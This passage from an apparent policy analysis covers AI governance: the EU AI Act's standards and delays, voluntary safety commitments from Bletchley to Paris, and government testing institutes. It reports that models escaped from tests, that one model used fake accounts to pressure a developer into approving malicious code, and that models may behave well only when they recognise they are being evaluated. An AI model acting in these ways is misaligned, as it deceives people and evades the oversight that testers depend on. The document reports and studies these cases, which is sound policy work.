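In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the work closely and check the result, but said the drafting was up to the standards bodies. It refused to release working documents. The Court had ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards, but the Commission argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and so fall outside that ruling. It added that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the standards.

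The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its expert groups to the committee. Those rules exclude people with a conflict of interest, so they would keep AI providers and their expertise off the committee.

That is a fair objection to excluding companies, but not to publishing the names of experts' employers, which wouldn't exclude anyone. The commercial argument doesn't apply to a list of employers either, because CEN and CENELEC don't sell one. The Commission had also told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The committee's internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each person. So officials will have to decide whether to approve these standards without an official record of who employed the people who wrote them.

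By April 2026 Anjinho considered the questions about monitoring largely answered. She asked for talks about the remaining questions, above all whether the Commission had any legal means to make the standards bodies more open (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. Her summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), gives three reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviews the substance of a standard before approving it, and it was working to involve civil society more. She still stressed the importance of transparency for measures that play such a large part in applying EU law, and suggested several ways to make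 the standards bodies more open. Her office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

The Commission did what the law requires of it, so the charge that it had simply handed the job to industry looks exaggerated. But Anjinho's decision doesn't settle whether companies have too much influence on the committee, because she was examining the Commission's conduct, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her remit.

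Her suggestions aren't binding, but legislators could act on the same concerns. The Commission has proposed a law to replace the 2012 regulation on standardisation. The think tank OpenForum Europe welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026). Parliament and the Council could use the law to require standards bodies to say who employs their experts.

### The calls for a pause

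The Commission wanted the AI standards in 2025, but by that spring it was clear that many would be late. In June, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said she wouldn't rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards weren't ready. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause the same month, citing the missing standards. So did CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Apple.

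On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies published an open letter asking the Commission for a two-year pause on the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and the duties for general-purpose models, which were a month away. The companies included Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas and Mistral, the only frontier AI company among them. A Commission spokesperson said the next day that there would be no pause.

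To catch up, CEN and CENELEC decided in October to let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and to allow standards to skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. They called this departure from the usual consensus "exceptional", as MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* reported. Some of the people leading the work objected and asked to return to the old procedure, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*. The shortcut disadvantaged civil society in particular, because its experts have no vote and depend on persuading people in the working groups.

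On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk duties would start after the Commission had confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, but no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Commission blamed the delay on missing standards, a lack of guidance and the slowness of member states in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules.

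Parliament and the Council agreed to the delay but sensibly replaced this mechanism with fixed dates. Under the Commission's version, companies on the committee would have known that every month of slow drafting could postpone the rules by another month, up to the final deadline. With fixed dates, slow drafting only leaves them less time to prepare.

### What the companies asked for and what they got

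*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the final text, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. The table compares its dates with the pause requested in the July letter. The letter didn't mention AI in regulated products separately, so the date in that row assumes that the pause would have covered it.

| Duties | Original start | With a two-year pause | Commission's proposal | Adopted |
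|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | August 2028 | December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2029 | August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2027 | No change | No change |

The companies wanted a 24-month delay and got 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second. They got no delay for general-purpose models, whose providers had already been subject to the new duties for almost a year when the regulation was adopted. The rules for these models mattered most to OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral because they apply directly to model developers.

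The regulation gave companies that offer chatbots and image generators a smaller concession. If their systems were on sale before August 2026, they had until 2 December 2026, four months longer than planned, to mark generated content in a form that machines can detect.

Some other changes are hard to attribute to lobbying by the largest companies. The regulation simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized firms and for slightly larger ones called small mid-caps, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Google and Microsoft are too big to benefit. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the regulation also bans AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, and gives the AI Office new enforcement powers.

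In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published a comparison of the Commission's digital omnibus proposals with the tech industry's lobbying papers, and concluded that large tech companies had shaped the proposals. Their analysis covered privacy law as well as the AI Act. It appeared six months before the final text, so it doesn't cover Parliament's and the Council's changes, such as the switch to fixed dates. It also shows that the Commission and the companies wanted similar things more clearly than it shows who persuaded whom. A month before the companies' letter, Virkkunen had already raised the possibility of delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules.

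### Lobbying or missing standards?

The pattern of the delay suggests that the missing standards were an important reason for it. The EU postponed the duties that depended on them and left alone the duties for general-purpose models, for which companies could use the Code. If lobbying had been the only cause, the frontier companies would probably have got some relief from the rules that affected them most. But the EU may also have left the model duties alone because they already applied by November 2025, and suspending a law in force is politically harder than postponing one that hasn't started.

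The EU still had choices without the standards. The high-risk duties are in the Act itself, and a company can comply with them without a standard, although with more expense and less certainty. Article 41 also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate, and these give the same presumption of conformity as standards do. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans at that stage to write any, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

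The Commission had reasons to ask for more time instead of writing its own specifications. Covering every high-risk requirement would have taken many of the AI Office's few technical staff, and the result might have been worse than the standards the committee was preparing. Small companies would have suffered most if the duties had started without standards or specifications. But the Commission had known about the problem since at least early 2025, when its officials reviewed the drafts, and it could have started then on specifications for the most urgent duties. The delay also suited the Commission politically, because it had promised to cut red tape and was under pressure from Washington.

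The late standards were probably a more important cause of the delay than lobbying. If the standards had been ready on time, the companies would have had to argue that the rules themselves were bad, an argument Parliament had rejected when it passed the Act. Some delay would also have been likely without the companies' letters, because several governments wanted one and the Commission was already considering it. Lobbying may have made the delay longer and easier to defend in public, but nobody has shown by how much.

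The two causes also overlap. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 set back work on one of the main standards by more than a year. According to the one expert who described the dispute from inside both committees, large tech companies were behind the push to use ISO/IEC 42001. The companies could benefit from a delay even if they didn't intend it. Someone rejected by biased hiring software in 2027 may still have a claim under older discrimination law, but until December of that year, the AI Act won't require the software's provider to have checked for the bias.

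## Voluntary commitments: Bletchley Park and the summits that followed

Unlike the Code and harmonised standards, a voluntary commitment is not backed by law, so its effect depends largely on whether outsiders can tell when a company breaks it. This is easiest when the company named a specific act and a date, when it leaves a public record of what it did, and when someone is responsible for judging the result.

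A promise to "invest in safety research" fails on all four counts, and nobody could show that a company had broken it. A promise to publish a testing policy by 10 February does much better, because the published policy is the record that the company kept its promise, and anyone can look for it on 11 February. However, no one has the job of judging the policy, which matters once people ask whether it is any good.

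### What companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies beforehand, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that did so in late October. The government also published a list of nine kinds of safety practice, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting them against theft. Researchers quickly reviewed the companies' statements before the summit opened, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024).

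This was only a request, but it was easier to check than anything the companies agreed to at the summit, because it specified an action and a deadline and resulted in documents that outsiders could compare.

On the first day of the summit, the attending countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls a landmark. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, 28 governments signed it. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* affirms that developers of unusually powerful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, and encourages them to be open about how they measure and reduce risks. Companies did not sign the Declaration, so it records what governments expected of them but does not bind them.

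The companies took part on the second day, in a separate statement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the Declaration but isn't on this list.

According to a UK government press release, the agreement gave governments a role in seeing that outsiders tested frontier models, so companies would no longer be solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe. Governments also hoped to build up their own testing capacity and, in time, develop shared standards.

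The companies had conceded an important principle, but the statement set no deadline for them to provide models for testing. In late April 2024, Politico reported that four developers had agreed at Bletchley to testing before release but three had yet to allow it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Without a deadline, it is hard to say whether those three had broken their word or were just slow. Neither side had to publish a record of which companies had given access to which models, so the public learned of the problem from a journalist.

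### Was the meeting too small?

Matt Clifford, who led the preparations, limited the summit to "about 100 attendees", partly because the venue is small, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). A small meeting also made sense because an agreement on testing needed the consent of the handful of companies that could build the models in question, and that consent would have been much harder to get with a thousand attendees.

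Just before the summit, more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals called it a missed opportunity in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. They argued that the people most affected by AI had been sidelined while a few large companies helped to shape the rules for their own products. They also thought the agenda focused on speculative dangers and neglected people who were already losing jobs or loans because of an algorithm.

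The complaint about the agenda was somewhat exaggerated. UKTN's list of planned topics included election disruption, the loss of social trust and worsening global inequality. Some well-known critics of the industry were also invited. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) attendee list includes the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Its *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) roundtable summaries describe first-day discussions among civil society, companies and governments.

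The complaint about access was better founded. The testing statement names only governments and companies, although this part of the summit dealt most directly with what companies would do. A few independent experts could have joined that session without making it unmanageable, and they could have asked for a date and a public record.

### The White House pledges

The American government had already obtained a broader set of promises in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, and Apple followed in July 2024.

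The companies made eight commitments. They agreed to have people attack their models to find faults, share information about risks with one another and with governments, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, and publicly report their models' abilities and limits. They would also study AI's risks to society and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

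The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available. A company that stayed slightly behind the leader could therefore keep releasing models that the promises never covered. The September version closed this gap by comparing each new model with the company's own best one.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

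OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta both got 66.7%. The average was about 53%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure fits the company scores they report, because the higher one would require at least one company to have got full marks, and none did. A zero here is weak evidence of bad security, because the companies hadn't promised to publish their security measures and publishing some details would help thieves.

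Some of the high marks are just as hard to interpret. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling images and sound, but many of them didn't make models that produce either. Such a company got four of its 30 points without labelling anything, which is as many as Apple got in total. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though Wang and colleagues note that its encrypted messaging prevents abuse from being detected.

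So the scores measure what a company has published that resembles its promises, but they don't show whether the promises led it to do anything. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, and may have scored well because they were already doing this work and had staff to write about it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them, and that companies report on each one after, say, six months, neither of which the White House had asked for.

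### A promise with a deadline: Seoul, May 2024

The next summit, in Seoul, produced a promise that was much easier to check. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies signed the commitments, and those that hadn't already published a safety framework promised to do so before the following summit in France. More companies joined later.

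In its framework, each company was to set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable and explain how it would keep risks below them. If it couldn't do so for a model, it would not develop or release that model. The companies chose their own thresholds, and the governments appointed nobody to check them.

The French summit opened on 10 February 2025. Only four companies had published a framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. By March 2025 twelve had, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A few of these companies might have published anyway, but the deadline probably explains much of the increase, since nothing comparable happened after Bletchley or the White House pledges.

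METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 20 signatories, including four that joined after the summit. Eight of the 20 had no framework on METR's list. Of these, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a document about on-device AI. The other six had published nothing that qualified: Mistral, Inflection, 01.AI, Minimax, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

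The Midas Project, an American watchdog, was stricter than METR. It found that most of the original 16 companies had not kept every part of the promise, and it singled out Mistral, Meta and xAI, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta had published a framework by then, but while METR recorded only whether a document existed, the Midas Project also checked whether it contained what the company had promised.

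### How good are the frameworks?

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. It scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them and who makes the decisions. Frameworks scored higher for firm commitments ("we will") than for tentative ones ("we may consider").

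Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each point would have scored 54%.

These marks look so poor partly because nobody in the AI industry has met the standard, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. The 54% figure is more useful because it shows what the companies have already found possible. The individual gaps are also more informative than the totals. Seven of the twelve companies had no provision for internal audit of their risk management, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

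Rankings depend heavily on what the assessors count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), while another tracker, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks, in which Meta described specific threat scenarios and Google DeepMind used more phrases like "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch also counted other evidence about safety practices. Another reason for caution is that SaferAI helped write the framework of the Abu Dhabi company G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

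The table shows how the seven frontier companies have done. It includes the Paris Call, a declaration of November 2026.

| Company | White House score (Wang and colleagues) | Framework promised at Seoul | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Signed the Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | Published | 33% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | 34% | Yes |
| Google | 76.7% | Published | 20% | No |
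| Microsoft | 73.3% | Published | 18% | Yes |
| Meta | 66.7% | Published | 21% | No |
| xAI | Did not sign | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 | 16% | No |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not published when the frameworks were scored | None | Yes |

Mistral is the clearest case of a broken promise, because it agreed to publish a safety framework by a fixed date and didn't. It has since signed the EU's Code, which also requires developers of the most capable models to write a framework, but they submit it to the AI Office and the public may never see it.

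### When a company loosens its framework

Suppose a company's framework bars it from releasing a model that scores above 50 on a test of hacking ability unless it adds certain safeguards. Its new model scores 60. The company could add the safeguards or hold the model back. It could also raise the limit to 70, and the model would then comply with the framework on the day of release.

This company may not have broken its promise. It published a framework on time, and the Seoul text expressly allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they are open about the change and give their reasons. Loosening a limit is also sometimes sensible. The hacking test may turn out to measure something harmless, and a company that could never relax a limit would set very cautious limits on paper or avoid numbers altogether.

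xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds on tests of cyber capabilities, and the final framework in August no longer contained them. They add that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

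xAI could reply that a draft isn't a commitment. But then it had no framework in February 2025 and missed the Seoul deadline by six months. If the draft did count, xAI released a model that exceeded its own thresholds and removed them the following month. It can't use the draft to meet the deadline and then disown what was in it.

Anthropic's change was more open, and arguably bigger. The May 2025 version of its policy restated the company's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a much more conditional promise to delay development, which depends partly on whether it believes it is ahead of its rivals. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

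Anthropic explained its change of approach, as the Seoul text requires. But the companies in Seoul had also promised not to build a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for falling behind competitors. The competition Anthropic faced in 2026 was foreseeable. Its argument may be correct as strategy, but it is an argument against having made the promise at all, and outsiders had relied on that promise when they judged the company's safety policy.

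OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025. It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce this publicly. It also removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. Google DeepMind, however, added harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. If one company lowered its standards, the others could then lower theirs. They also found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. If a company doesn't publish a list of changes, outsiders have to compare the versions line by line, and they still can't tell whether a change improves the method or lowers the standard.

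The timing of a change is probably the best clue to the company's motive. A company that revises a threshold a year before any of its models come near it is likely to be judging the test on its merits. If it makes the same revision after a model has crossed the threshold, it has a strong interest in the result. Most of this problem would go away if a looser threshold applied only to models that the company starts testing after it announces the change. The Seoul commitments contain no such rule. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a developer may be able to avoid the fine by rewriting the framework first.

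### From Paris to New Delhi, and back to Paris

The Seoul frameworks were due by the AI Action Summit in France in February 2025, but the hosts had largely moved on to other subjects, particularly investment and access to AI. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States refused. Nobody at the summit formally reviewed which companies had kept the Seoul promise, so METR, the Midas Project and other outsiders did that work.

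At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, companies agreed to share findings from anonymised data on how people use AI and to get better at testing models in many languages. These new aims are useful, particularly for countries that earlier summits had neglected, but they did not strengthen the existing commitments on dangerous capabilities.

President Macron returned to that subject on 9 November 2026, after a summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 50 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, discussed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, as did ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

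The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Google's absence is more surprising than Meta's, because Google had signed the White House pledges, the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code.

The published versions of the statement differ in their signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the six countries and ten companies above and notes that the statement is open to new endorsements. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out Sakana AI. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification".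 The Canadian version lacks "and verification", the part that matters most for checking whether a promise is kept.

In the strongest commitment in the Paris Call, developers promise to have mechanisms that can shut down a model they control, including during training and internal use. This covers the period before release, when the EU's AI Act may not apply, and responds to what went wrong in the summer. A company could demonstrate such a mechanism to an outside expert in an afternoon, but the text contains no deadline for having one and no provision for an outside expert to check it.

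The commitment on outside evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support such evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never allowed independent evaluation could argue that refusing it is consistent with its existing practice. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents. They agree only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

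CeSIA, the French nonprofit that had joined Pour Demain's letter to EU leaders, complained that the declaration is too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, so each company still decides for itself how dangerous a model may be. A defender could answer that a stricter text would have had fewer signatures, and that a shared format for test results would at least let outsiders compare the companies. That is a reasonable defence of a first step, but it was less convincing in 2026 than it would have been in 2023, because the companies had already accepted a deadline at Seoul.

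### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Three weeks later Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed another agreement, the Manchester Compact, which he hopes the G20 countries will adopt during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails". People must be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about what they know and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public must be able to trust that AI is used for good ends and stays out of the wrong hands.

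Two of these could quite easily be made checkable. "Quick" could be defined as 72 hours, and a named body could decide which experts get access and publish what they find. The last guardrail is more of a hope, and it is hard to imagine what would count as breaking it.

The AI Security Institute is supposed to provide the details in proposals for international standards, which it will publish before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent and to work with the institute on these standards. Before announcing the plan, he spoke to Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. He insisted that elected governments must shape AI's future.

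The companies will therefore be commenting on standards that they would have to meet, as they did with the EU's Code, and Burnham's office hasn't announced an equivalent role for anyone else. This matters more because a British AI law has to wait for an international agreement, even though Business Quarter reports pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. If the negotiations continue through 2027, companies in Britain will have only their voluntary commitments to follow until then.

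## Access to models: company agreements with government testing institutes

At Bletchley Park, companies agreed to let governments test their models, but they didn't specify when they would give access or how much. Access can range from an ordinary customer account to the company's own test records, and a tester with only a customer account will miss most of what a government needs to know.

### Degrees of access

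Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help an attacker break into a network. If its testers have only the public interface, they can only type requests, as any customer could. If the model refuses, they learn that its safeguards held against those requests, but not whether it could have done the job. They also can't start testing until release day, when attackers get access too.

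Early access lets testers examine a model before release, when the company can still fix faults before anyone exploits them. The length of access matters because testers who have a model for three days will miss abilities that users discover in a month.

To measure what a model can do, testers need a version with its safeguards removed. For example, if the ordinary version completes 5% of the test break-ins and the version without safeguards completes 60%, the government learns that the public's protection depends almost entirely on safeguards that a clever user may get around.

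Some companies also show testers the model's written reasoning or its internal computations, which can help testers tell whether the model behaved well only because it had recognised a test. Internal documents can show whether the company's own staff found something worse than the testers did, or whether the company changed the model after the testers had finished.

Each step up in access exposes more of the company's secrets and makes a leak more damaging, so companies have legitimate reasons to be careful. But a government tells the public very little when it announces that it has "tested" a model without specifying what access it had.

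### Britain's institute

In April 2024, when the British institute was less than six months old, Politico reported that three of four developers had yet to allow testing before release. Access improved fairly quickly after that. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. In the autumn the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and then OpenAI's o1, looking at biology, hacking and software development. They could routinely get around the safeguards on Anthropic's model. The institutes published their reports about four weeks after Anthropic released its model and two weeks after OpenAI released o1, so the companies could use the findings before release but the public couldn't.

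In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. This was a loss for people worried about discrimination, because the institute had better access to unreleased models than any other British body.

Its later work includes findings that reflect badly on a company. During one of the institute's evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute and Anthropic agreed that this was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models had done better. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised that they were being evaluated.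 If the second explanation is right, the better results are not reassuring. Only testers with deep access have much chance of finding out, and the public disagreement is a good sign that the institute doesn't simply repeat what Anthropic tells it.

### The American centre

The American government once had a legal right to some of this information. In January 2024 the Biden administration began requiring developers of major AI systems to report their safety test results, as Boak (2024) described in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. The act gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order behind the requirement a year later. The voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with the American institute in August 2024 stayed in place, and gave the institute access to the companies' major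 models before and after release.

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of frontier companies with such agreements to five. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement from the centre's parent agency, NIST, gives more detail than usual about access. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, experts from across government may take part, and testing can take place in classified settings. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the administration's priorities.

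The White House then added its own voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It finalised the framework on 3 August but disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders therefore cannot check it for company influence the way they could check the drafts of the EU's Code.

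The centre's independence is also in doubt. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although it is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. The story, which PBS News carried as *AP sources* (2026), gives the centre's latest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

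Outside auditors will soon join the government institutes in testing models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed with the White House to hire safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). But an auditor hired by the company it examines has a reason to keep that company happy, which a government tester doesn't have in the same way.

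### Who may publish, and what happens after a bad result

The terms of these agreements are mostly secret. NIST's announcement doesn't explain whether the centre can publish a finding without the company's consent, or whether a company has to delay a release while testing continues. It describes the results as supporting "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides what to do about them.

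The British institute has been somewhat clearer about its role, saying that it isn't a regulator, doesn't certify models as safe, and publishes only selected results. It leaves out commercially sensitive details and anything that could endanger national security. These exceptions are reasonable, but they mean outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished result was dangerous, embarrassing or unimportant.

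The voluntary system can work quickly. In 2025 the American centre found weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, which could have let an attacker take over the session. OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day. A formal order would have taken much longer. But OpenAI had good reason to act, because the weaknesses threatened its customers and were easy to fix. If either institute found a model too dangerous to release at all, the company's interests would conflict with the public's, and the institute could only advise, warn ministers or, where the terms allow it, go public.

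### Washington steps between the companies and the British testers

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic had never left the institute out before. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra that week, so at first this looked like Anthropic's own choice. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

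Two weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first, and that it did this with every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Stan (2026), summarising the report in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that Anthropic appeared to have agreed. By then the companies had also launched Claude Opus 5.5 and two more GPT-6 models, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called this the institute's second blow in a month.

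It is hard to know how free Anthropic was to refuse. Over the summer the administration had banned exports of the previous generation of Mythos, after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass its guardrails. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration in July as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company in that position would think carefully before refusing a request, even if the law didn't require it to comply.

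The White House backed down in October, a change for which Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied, the Telegraph reported. On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute would keep its early access. Asked whether this would last, he said a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

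The official's explanation has some merit, because if a model can find flaws in American government networks, it makes sense to repair those networks before more people get access to it. But Britain is a close ally whose institute had tested such models for two years, and the delay left it without access to Mythos 5.1 while American organisations were already using it.

### Memoranda, jobs and a postponed law

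The British government works with these companies on more than testing. The government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on the day it renamed the institute, another with OpenAI in July 2025 and a third with Google DeepMind that December, none of them legally binding. Each combines cooperation on safety with other government aims, such as AI tools for public services, investment in data centres, or early use of scientific models by British researchers.

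The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also handles these deals. Officials who hope a company will build a data centre in Britain may not welcome a test report that embarrasses it. There is no public evidence that this possible conflict of interest has changed a result, and the Mythos 5 findings suggest that it hasn't. But the concern would be easier to dismiss if the institute answered to a different department.

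People also move between AI companies and government. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had worked at OpenAI before that. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also came from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, on condition that he not lobby the government for them for two years after leaving office.

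The institutes needed such recruits because few people outside the companies had worked on a frontier model. Moves from the institutes to the companies are more worrying. A tester who hopes for a job at Anthropic may hesitate to write a harsh report about it, and one who takes the job brings knowledge of how the government tests models. A waiting period before senior testers could join a company would reduce both problems, but it would also make recruiting harder for institutes that already struggle to match the companies' pay.

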